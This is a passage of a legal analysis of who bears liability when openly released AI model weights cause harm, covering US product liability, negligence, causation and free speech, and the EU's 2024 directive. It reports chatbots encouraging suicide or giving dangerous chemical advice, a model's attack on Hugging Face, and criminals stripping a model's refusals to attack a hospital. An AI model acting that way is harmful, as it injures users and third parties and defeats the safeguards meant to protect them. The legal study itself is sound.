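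The strategy expressly spared open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. The administration wanted responsibility to fall on whoever was best able to prevent harm, and assumed this was usually the company selling the finished product. That makes sense when a volunteer maintains a small piece of code, which a company can read and repair before using it. It makes less sense for Tarn's model, because Medley can test the model and add filters but cannot read billions of weights to find out what is wrong with them.

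The Biden administration arranged for legal scholars to discuss possible liability rules, but Congress passed no such law before Biden left office in January 2025. Ball wrote early that year that attempts to legislate for general software liability had mostly faltered in the United States, while the EU had gone ahead. In June, President Trump cancelled a related requirement that federal software suppliers submit machine-readable proof of their security practices.

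### Courts begin to treat apps as products

Judges have been more active than Congress. One of Ball's examples of cracks in what he calls software's "liability wall" is a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Three young men died in a crash after one of them used it at over 100 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the appeals court decided only that Section 230 did not block the claim, though Ball treats the case as a finding of liability. The ruling still mattered because it showed other claimants that they could sue over a company's own design rather than over what users posted.

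Since then, courts have disagreed about whether apps are products, even within California. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article from the California Constitution Center arguing that product liability should cover social media, describes many of the Californian rulings. The main decisions are:

| Year | Case | Court | Is it a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 2022 | *Doe v. Uber*, *Flores v. Uber* | California trial courts | No, mainly a transport service |
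| 2022 | *Brookes v. Lyft* | Florida trial court | Yes |
| 2023 | *Jacobs v. Meta* | California trial court | No, more like a service |
| 2023 | *Ziencik v. Snap* | Federal trial court in California | No |
| 2023 | *Social Media Cases* | California trial court | No |
| 2023 | *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* | Federal trial court in California | Some features are |
| 2024 | *Neville v. Snap* | California trial court | Undecided, but the claim could continue |
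| 2024 | *In re Uber Passenger Sexual Assault* | Federal trial court in California | Yes |
| 2025 | *Ameer v. Lyft* | Missouri appeal court | Yes |

The judge in the *Social Media Cases* thought that platforms were services because they are intangible. She also doubted that the usual tests for a defective design could work when everyone uses a platform differently. She compared the product claims to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole" and thought negligence was more suitable.

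The federal judge handling parallel cases from across the country asked whether each feature resembled something tangible, rather than classifying whole platforms. She allowed claims about parental controls, limits on time in the app and filters that alter people's faces. The judge in *Neville*, a case about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, called the choice between a product and a service a "false dichotomy" and declined to decide it before hearing evidence.

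SCOCAblog argues that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture with it. Likewise, an algorithm may show each user something different, but the company supplies everyone with the same algorithm. This seems right, and it answers the point about different uses well. It gives less support to the claim that a company that operates the platform every day is only supplying a product.

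Most of these decisions come from trial courts, which do not bind each other. *Ameer v. Lyft* has more authority because an appeals court decided it, although Missouri's supreme court could still overrule it. Ramakrishnan describes it as one of several prominent appellate decisions that treat software as a product, but the other ruling he cites in support is the federal trial judge's decision on social media.

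Claimants can also win without settling whether software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that had harmed a young user. The judge had earlier ruled that platforms are not products, which kept the product liability claims from the jury, but the claimant won on negligence.

### Chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character A.I., an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

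The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The judge held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

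Garcia complained about both the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge allowed the product claims to proceed because, on Garcia's account, the harmful conversations were possible only because of those design choices.

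Ramakrishnan summarises the order as holding that such chatbots are products, but the order is narrower than that. The judge distinguished the app's design from its content, and much of what people dislike about a chatbot could count as either. For instance, if a model encourages a suicidal user, the words are expression, but the model's tendency to produce them results from how the company trained it.

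The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-expression campaign group FIRE, criticises her analysis of this point as cursory. It also notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the order and no jury heard the evidence.

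The claim against Google is particularly relevant to open release. Garcia claimed that Google had supplied a component of the app, the underlying model. The judge held that Google would not be a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that engineers had first built the model at Google, and that Google had provided computing services suited to Character Technologies' needs. Those allegations were enough for the claim to continue. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider evidence from Google about how it had addressed the problems its employees identified in 2021.

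Many more cases have followed. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped suits against OpenAI for joint handling as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review put the number of suits at twelve. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. The proceeding's name does not mean that the court has accepted ChatGPT as a product. In October, the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

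The companies still contest this. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product and that the company should not be liable for a criminal's use of factual information. In a case brought by a father whose son had killed himself, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

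Some of the 2026 rulings dealt only with procedure. In April, a federal judge in California refused to pause a suit against OpenAI while a related state case went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both suits include strict liability claims, but the judge was deciding which court should hear the dispute.

A ruling that chatbots are products would not settle these cases. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. A jury would still have to decide whether the design was defective despite the referrals OpenAI describes, and whether it caused his death.

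### From a hosted app to a file of weights

All of these defendants run the apps that claimants blame. Tarn does not, which in one respect makes its model look more like a product. Meta and OpenAI can argue that they provide a continuing service, but Tarn does nothing for Felix after he downloads the file. Every downloader gets an identical copy, has no dealings with Tarn and cannot see the copy's defects. SCOCAblog relies on these features of mass production, which fit a file of weights better than Instagram. A judge who accepts that software can be a product should therefore have little trouble treating the file as one, leaving aside whether Tarn distributed it "commercially" when it charged nothing.

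Showing a defect is harder. Many of the features at issue in these cases, such as age checks, time limits and reporting buttons, belong to an app. Tarn's file contains none of them, and whoever builds an app around the model has to supply them. Dana can complain to Medley about their absence, but Felix can't make that complaint because he ran the model on its own. He followed bad advice about chemicals, so his claim looks similar to the mushroom pickers' unsuccessful claim in *Winter*.

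Felix has two reasonable replies. The judges in *Winter* wanted to protect authors, and no author wrote the answer he followed. He can also blame the model's general tendency to give confident chemical recipes without warnings, which results from Tarn's training and would affect other users too. *Garcia* gives him some support. When the judge considered Google's liability, the alleged defect was the humanlike character of the language model itself, and she accepted that a model could be a defective component of someone else's app. Felix's case would be stronger with evidence of many similar answers than with a single bad one.

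The *Winter* problem is also smaller when a model acts by itself. If a model controlling a pump sets the wrong flow rate, nobody reads an idea and decides whether to follow it. The model is then much more like a chart or a compass, so the *Jeppesen* cases are the closer precedent.

Tarn might rely on the judge's remark about technology that Google had made public. But the judge supported that remark by citing a case in which a drug company had copied the wording of a competitor's label. Copying a published label or method is different from installing a file that somebody else made. Medley's app contains the weights that Tarn trained and Joost altered, just as MacPherson's Buick contained a wheel made by another company.

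Another difficulty is that training is, as Ramakrishnan points out, an automated search in which weights are "discovered rather than designed". An injured person's real complaint may be that the developer did not test the model enough to find a dangerous tendency. Asking a jury to compare the model with "an alternative design" addresses that complaint only indirectly, and he thinks it could confuse them. A judge could treat the choice of training data and methods as design, but the claimant would still have to show what a safer version would have looked like.

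Product liability fits Ruth's case least well, because the model did what the criminal asked, and did it well. She objects that Tarn published such a capable model when anyone could remove its safeguards. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example of a developer who gives a dangerous but useful model to someone who clearly cannot be trusted with it, when no available design would have prevented the misuse. The legal question there is whether the developer was negligent in deciding to release the model.

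Even there, *Garcia* only partly helps her. The judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were "in a position to control" it. Character Technologies could change its app at any time. Tarn could control the risk only until it uploaded the weights, so Ruth would have to persuade a court that control over the decision to publish is enough.

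## Can an injured person in the United States sue someone who gave a model away?

In July 2026, three Tennessee teenagers who were suing Elon Musk's AI company in a federal court in California added Stability AI as a defendant. Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion, a family of image-generating models. The teenagers allege that someone used a phone app that relied on Stability AI's models to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Their claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI replied that it takes safety seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards".

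The teenagers are in much the same position as Dana and Ruth, except that their injuries are not bodily. They never dealt with the company that released the model, a second party built the app, and a third misused it.

### When is a free release commercial?

Product liability applies to people in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, and a company can be liable even if it charges nothing. Under section 20(b) of the *Restatement* on product liability, commercial distributors include those who provide products "as a means of promoting" the use of those products or "some other commercial activity". This includes free samples. In *McKisson v. Sales Affiliates* (1967), Texas's supreme court applied strict liability to a free sample of a hair product.

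Ramakrishnan applies the rule to an example in which a developer publishes a model's weights without adequately checking whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, and it induces the teenager to self-harm. If the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, product liability arguably applies, though he does not think this is entirely clear. If the developer had no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply. The family's product liability claim therefore depends on the developer's motive, even though the carelessness and the injury are the same in both cases.

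The commercial advantage may be indirect. Ramakrishnan mentions "commoditizing the complement", which means making something free because people use it together with something you sell. A company that rents out computing power, for example, gains when good models cost nothing. The evidence is plainer for Moonshot AI, which reportedly asked for a share of its partners' revenue and would struggle to present Kimi K3 as philanthropy. A university laboratory that posts weights alongside a research paper has a much better argument, and Joost, who shared his version as a hobby, has an even better one. Tarn is a company, so Felix's lawyers would ask for its investor presentations and any plans for a paid service.

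Courts could drop the commercial requirement. They have extended product liability before, as when California's supreme court applied it to leased goods in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970). But Shell leased trucks as a business, and Ramakrishnan warns of a side effect if product liability also covered non-commercial releases. Because it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and puts it online in a small free app would be liable along with the original developer, even if the hobbyist could not have found the defect. California courts justify strict liability partly because a business can press for safer products and spread the cost of accidents among its customers, neither of which the hobbyist can do. Judges could make exceptions, but it seems simpler to leave non-commercial releases to negligence.

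### Negligence and the decision to publish

A negligence claim does not require a sale, a commercial motive or even a product. The ordinary duty of care, set out in section 7 of the *Restatement* on physical and emotional harm, has no general exception for people who give things away. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the contrary assumption to a discredited theory of charitable immunity. Felix, Dana and Ruth all suffered bodily injuries, so the ordinary duty appears to cover them. The Tennessee teenagers did not, so they may find it harder to establish a duty. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, also rely on federal statutes, including Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual exploitation sue for damages.

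Judges can still rule that no duty exists in a whole class of cases, even when the harm was foreseeable. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that their customers have driving licences. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught Covid from her husband, who had allegedly caught it at work. California's supreme court held that his employer owed her no duty, largely because a duty to every employee's household would place too great a burden on employers and the community.

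AI developers can make a similar argument. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that liability should attach only to specific applications, never to the general models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but he accepts that judges may need to narrow the duty for a model's ordinary abilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would hold the developer liable for that. Ruth's case is stronger because Tarn's model helped carry out the attack, although a general-purpose coding model may well be able both to teach programming and to help with attacks.

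If Tarn owed a duty, the claimant must show that Tarn breached it. Felix would probably argue that Tarn should have tested or trained the model better. Ruth complains that Tarn should have kept the weights on its own servers, where it could watch for attackers. To apply Hand's formula to that choice, suppose that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model through an API, raises the chance of a $2 billion attack from 1% to 3%. The extra expected loss is 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million. Publishing is then careless if its extra benefits over API access, including those to researchers, hospitals and small businesses as well as to Tarn, are worth less than $40 million. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the added risk may be close to zero. Experts for each side would lack good data and offer very different figures.

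Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, doubts that negligence law can deal with the decision to release a model. Courts usually ask how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it. For example, they ask how a driver drove and ignore whether the trip was worth making. On this view, a developer that took every known precaution might escape liability for releasing a model that nobody could make safe.

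Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes condemn the decision itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which arose from the death of a woman who had taken a diet drug, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid remarked that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people should not play there. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury it had released a dangerous model because it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish.

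His reply is partly persuasive, but a drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, and plenty of people can use Tarn's model harmlessly. Ruth's argument would be stronger if she presented API access as a precaution that Tarn rejected, because a jury can compare two ways of supplying the same model more easily than it can decide whether the model should exist.

Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals might help Felix. It would let a jury infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, so that the victim doesn't have to reconstruct what went wrong in training. Judges already allow this inference for accidents that rarely happen without negligence, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A recipe for toxic gas in answer to a question about cleaning a water tank might justify it too. Ruth could not use this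 inference, because the model did what the criminal wanted.

Evidence that a developer abandoned a safeguard can help a plaintiff more than any of these arguments. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that Stability AI made one version of its model with stronger restrictions, found that users disliked it, and removed the restrictions from the next. Some evidence outside the complaint supports this. Michigan Public cites a 2022 report in The Verge that the company had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, which angered some users. Researchers later found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual and other unsafe content. These findings do not establish why Stability AI changed course. But if the plaintiffs can prove their account, they can point to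 a safer design that the company had already released.

### When a criminal uses the model

Under section 449 of the second *Restatement of Torts*, a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made a crime likely can still be liable when someone commits that crime. So if Tarn was careless to publish the model because people would use it to break into networks, the fact that someone else committed the break-in does not by itself free Tarn from liability.

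One precedent comes from the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing the spores to several recipients in the United States. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, inhaled the spores and died. His widow, Maureen, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax had come from one of their laboratories and that samples had been missing from an Army laboratory as early as 1992. The defendants argued that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal.

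In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida ruled for the plaintiff by four votes to one. It held that a laboratory working with materials like anthrax owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their "unauthorized interception and dissemination". In Florida, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" normally has a duty to act carefully, and the duty grows with the risk. The court also stressed that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose.

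Ruth can use much of this reasoning. She was a stranger with no way to protect herself, and Tarn could foresee that somebody would remove the model's refusals. She also has one advantage over Maureen Stevens, because uploading a file is obviously an act. In Stevens's case, the government argued that it had merely failed to act, which usually leads to less liability, and the court had to explain why careless handling of anthrax counts as an act.

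The comparison has limits. The Supreme Court of Florida decided only that the suit could continue, and left causation for the trial court. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million, so no jury decided the claim against it. Maureen Stevens also complained of poor security. Nobody benefits when anthrax leaves a laboratory by mistake, and a laboratory can improve its security without stopping its research. Tarn published its model on purpose, and many people found it useful. *Stevens* is therefore a closer match for a developer that lets thieves steal its weights, which is how Ramakrishnan uses it. It supports the view that Tarn had a duty, but gives little guidance on whether publication was reasonable.

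Other courts have ruled for suppliers whose products were misused by criminals. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the centre's owner sued fertiliser companies, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the bombers had altered the products and a few earlier incidents had not made such an attack foreseeable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty of care in how they marketed handguns. The judges worried about limitless liability and doubted that the manufacturers could control what criminals did.

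Tarn would cite both decisions, and *Hamilton* is the greater threat to Ruth's claim. Fertiliser companies could argue that bombings were rare. A company that releases a model today often knows from its own tests, or from those of a government institute, how well the model can attack a network, so foreseeability is becoming the easier part of her claim. But *Hamilton* rests on a policy about duty, which would protect Tarn even if the crime was easy to predict. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the supplier knew about a particular buyer's plans. In *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical* (1975), which the *Stevens* court cited, an appeals court allowed a claim against a company that had allegedly sold chemicals knowing the buyer would put them into illegal firework kits. Tarn, by contrast, knew nothing about the people who downloaded its model.

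Ruth's prospects therefore depend heavily on which state's law applies and on how that state divides damages among those at fault. Some states could make Tarn pay all her damages if the criminal can't, while others would make it pay only for its own share of the fault, which a jury might set low.

### Proof without logs

Felix is in the best position to prove what happened. He has the conversation on his own computer, and he can show that his copy of the model is genuine by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with the hash of Tarn's original. His expert can then put the same question to the same weights a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. Someone suing over a closed model may find this harder, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the version that caused the harm. Dana can demand Medley's records, but Ruth may have no evidence at all.

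A developer's logs may show who requested what through its API, but when a criminal runs open weights on a private machine, the only record may be on that machine. In the suit over the sexual images, one of the other plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, and that the company failed to give police his IP address despite repeated requests. Stability AI has no IP address to give police when someone makes images with Stable Diffusion at home. The teenagers linked their images to Stability AI's models only because investigators could trace the images to an app on someone's phone.

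Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release, because victims will find it harder to connect their injuries to the model. Nobel and colleagues similarly conclude that the least reversible kind of openness may carry the least legal risk. A negligence rule partly corrects this incentive, since a developer that chooses the riskier method without a good reason looks more careless. But Ruth still has to prove causation before Tarn pays anything.

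An injured person must normally show that her account is more likely than not to be true. If five open models could have carried out the attack, and criminals use them equally often, the chance that her attacker used Tarn's model is 20%. She therefore loses against Tarn and, for the same reason, against the developers of the other four.

California's supreme court faced a version of this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each company paying in proportion to its share. If Ruth's damages were $10 million, Tarn would owe $2 million.

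The solution fits AI models badly. DES was the same drug whoever made it, whereas models differ in ability, and some releasers may have behaved responsibly. Nobody has reliable figures for how often criminals use each model. The court in *Hamilton* rejected market-share liability for handguns for related reasons. An older Californian case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), might help if the police found two models on the attacker's computer that could have helped with the attack. In that case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not prove whose shot hit his eye, so the court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. Ruth would have to show that both releasers were negligent, and this approach would not work with fifty possible releasers.

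Even if Ruth can prove which model the attacker used, she must still connect her injury to Tarn's carelessness. If Tarn skipped some safety tests, for example, she has to show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that Tarn would then have acted differently. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle because nobody can trace a failure through the model's weights. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates how flexible courts are once a claimant has strong evidence of negligence.

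His best example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A woman took twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug because of a mistake at a naval hospital, and died of a rare lung disease. Nobody could say for certain that the normal dose would have been harmless. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This reasoning would help Ruth argue that poor testing, or the decision to publish, caused a network attack. It would not help her identify the model, since in *Zuchowicz* everyone knew which drug the woman had taken.

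Courts also often presume that people would have heeded a proper warning. Felix could use that presumption if Tarn's documentation should have warned against relying on the model for chemical advice. The presumption doesn't help when a criminal used the model to cause the injury, because a criminal would have ignored the warning.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is the closest case to the problem of missing logs. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Ruth could argue that API access would likewise have hindered the attack and recorded it. It is a good argument, but a statute had required specific precautions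 from the motel. If a court used *Haft* against every developer without logs, it would shift the burden of proof for open release in general. A judge would probably want convincing evidence that this particular release was careless, and some evidence that the attacker had used Tarn's model.

Identifying the model also doesn't help a claimant much if they can't find or reach its releaser. Choi's earlier article on open-source code lists anonymity among the obstacles to enforcing the law and describes the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers. Someone using the name "JiaT75" spent years winning the trust of its sole maintainer, took over and added a hidden way in for attackers. Security researchers suspect a group of hackers invented the name. The companies behind leading models are easy to identify, but many are Chinese. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro*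 (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker could not sue an English manufacturer in New Jersey over a machine that had injured his hand, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. A foreign releaser could likewise argue that it merely put a file on the internet. Even if that argument fails, collecting an American judgment in China is difficult.

### Is releasing a capable model abnormally dangerous?

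Ruth would not have to prove carelessness if the law put Tarn's release in the same category as blasting, which carries strict liability. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in that category. Writing shortly after the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, he reasons that developers describe their own models as increasingly good at hacking and their safeguards as imperfect, so a serious risk remains whatever precautions they take. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer would have done, and AI companies would bear costs that now fall on others.

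Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally centred on physical harm, which makes it hard to apply to stolen data or money. This isn't a problem for Ruth, who suffered brain damage. But he proposes holding hosting providers and users liable, and Tarn neither hosted nor used the model that hurt Ruth.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is hard to extend from the user to the supplier. Under section 20 of the *Restatement* on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting can throw rock through a neighbour's roof even when nobody makes a mistake, but the attack on Ruth's hospital happened because somebody committed a crime. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court refused to impose strict liability on a gun maker because the danger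 came from misuse of the gun. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have generally treated sellers of dangerous goods the same way.

Section 20 also excludes activities in common usage. Few companies can train a leading model, so Ruth could argue that releasing one is still uncommon. However, the official commentary treats supplying electricity as common even though only a few companies do it, and open models are spreading quickly. Ramakrishnan expects the exclusion to become a greater obstacle as more developers release models with dangerous abilities.

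State legislatures could remove these obstacles by statute. Ramakrishnan would still object, because strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes while most of the benefits go to other people. An openly released hacking model might help defenders more than attackers, yet its developer would pay for every attack. Advocates of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from making its model refuse useful requests that carry some risk, such as a question about safe doses of a common medicine. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would prevent this, and he doubts that any government could administer one.

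He also asks which models would count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. A legislature could choose a measurable threshold, such as completing a standard simulated attack. But many free models might pass the same test a year later, when one more release would add little danger. A court applying negligence can take account of that change, which makes negligence the better general rule. The case for strict liability is strongest for the first open release of a severe new capability, which adds the most danger. Under either rule, Ruth would have to prove that the attacker used Tarn's model.

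### Are weights protected speech?

Tarn could raise the First Amendment against all of these claims. The amendment limits private lawsuits as well as government censorship, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the power of the state. In *Garcia*, the First Amendment argument concerned what the chatbot wrote. Tarn can also argue that publishing the weights was itself speech.

A defendant who argued that releasing a model is protected speech would rely most on *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

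Programmers write and read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but people cannot read a file of weights that way. Courts have also allowed restrictions on code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not any idea the program expressed.

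Nobel and colleagues call the constitutional position unclear and cite scholars on both sides. Rozenshtein, a co-author, has argued elsewhere that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The lawyer Michael Paradis argues that regulations aimed at large language models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws pass.

An ordinary negligence claim is easier to defend under the First Amendment than the rules Paradis has in mind, because it is not aimed at language models. California's supreme court took a similar approach in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court upheld a verdict against the station. It briefly rejected the First Amendment defence because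 the dead driver's family was suing over the danger the broadcast created on the roads.

On that reasoning, the defence should work less well against Ruth, who is suing over a capacity to break into computers, than against Felix, who is suing over a paragraph of bad advice. Judges have long protected the publishers of bad advice, including the publisher of the mushroom book in *Winter*.

American courts are more suspicious of orders that forbid publication than of damages awarded afterwards, so an order to stop releasing weights would raise a harder constitutional problem than an order to pay Ruth damages. The plaintiffs suing Stability AI want both money and better guardrails, but if they win, an order for better guardrails could apply only to future models.

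## What does the EU's new product liability law do to openly released models?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software among products, so if Felix lived in Germany, he would not have to persuade a judge that software can be one. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defect injures somebody. They cannot exclude this liability by contract, so Tarn's blanket disclaimer would be no defence. But the directive does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. Whether Tarn has to pay Felix may therefore depend more on why it published the model than on its licence.

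The new rules cover products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to interpret them.

### From the 1985 directive to the 2024 one

EU member states have to put a directive's rules into their own law. Under the first product liability directive, 85/374/EEC of 1985, an injured person had to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but not that the producer had been careless. Producers already could not contract out of their liability. The directive covered movable goods and electricity, but it was unclear whether it covered software. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, told the Parliament in the late 1980s that it thought software was covered, but the EU's Court of Justice never settled the question.

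The court decided a case much like Felix's. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper's physical qualities.

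On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives, one of which revised the 1985 product liability rules. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes how that revision changed before it was adopted. The Parliament wanted to exempt very small software companies whenever somebody else would be liable for the damage. The final text only allows a small company to agree with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't pass the cost of a claim back to it. The Commission had mentioned open-source developers only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a directive, which guide judges but don't bind them. The final directive exempts these developers in Article 2, which is binding.

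The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims that depend on fault, such as negligence. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU therefore has common rules for defective AI products, but each country's own law still governs negligence claims against AI developers.

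### Germany and Austria

Germany's parliament passed its new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026, and the act appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The bill the government introduced in February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), defines products to include software but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A separate clause protects the makers of such software when another manufacturer builds it into a product.

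This wording follows the directive closely because Article 3 forbids member states to give injured people more or less protection than the directive does, except where the directive expressly allows it. A country therefore could not widen the exemption to encourage open models, or narrow it because it feared them.

Austria is late in writing the directive into national law. Its justice ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, advises other small businesses not to count on the delay, because the directive leaves the country little choice about the content of its law. That advice is sensible, but the delay could still weaken an injured person's claim. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself create obligations between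 private parties. Until Austria acts, someone injured there by a faulty app has to rely on a 1988 statute that defines a product as a physical thing. Judges must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as they can, but it is hard to treat a download as "physical". The injured person might instead claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay, or Austria might later pass an act that applies retroactively from 9 December.

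The starting date is harder to apply to AI models. The old rules continue to govern products that manufacturers placed on the market before 9 December 2026, and Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. EU guidance on product rules normally treats each individual item as placed on the market separately, so a car built in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design dates from 2025. A court could likewise treat every download as a new supply, or it could treat the upload as a single event that covers all later copies. On the second view, models uploaded before 9 December stay under the old law however long people keep downloading them. The same choice affects when claims expire, since an injured person generally loses the right to compensation ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market.

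### Who can claim, and for what

Any individual can claim, including someone who never bought or used the product, so Ruth, Felix and Dana are all covered. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, but an insurer that has paid for a victim's treatment can take over the victim's claim. This matters because a German health insurer has lawyers and money, which Felix may not have.

The directive limits the kinds of harm that count:

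| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Felix's lungs, Dana's kidneys, Ruth's brain damage | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Felix's water tank at home | Yes |
| Family photos that a faulty AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Work files that the same agent deletes | No |
| Medley's lost subscriptions | No |
| The hospital's ruined equipment | No |
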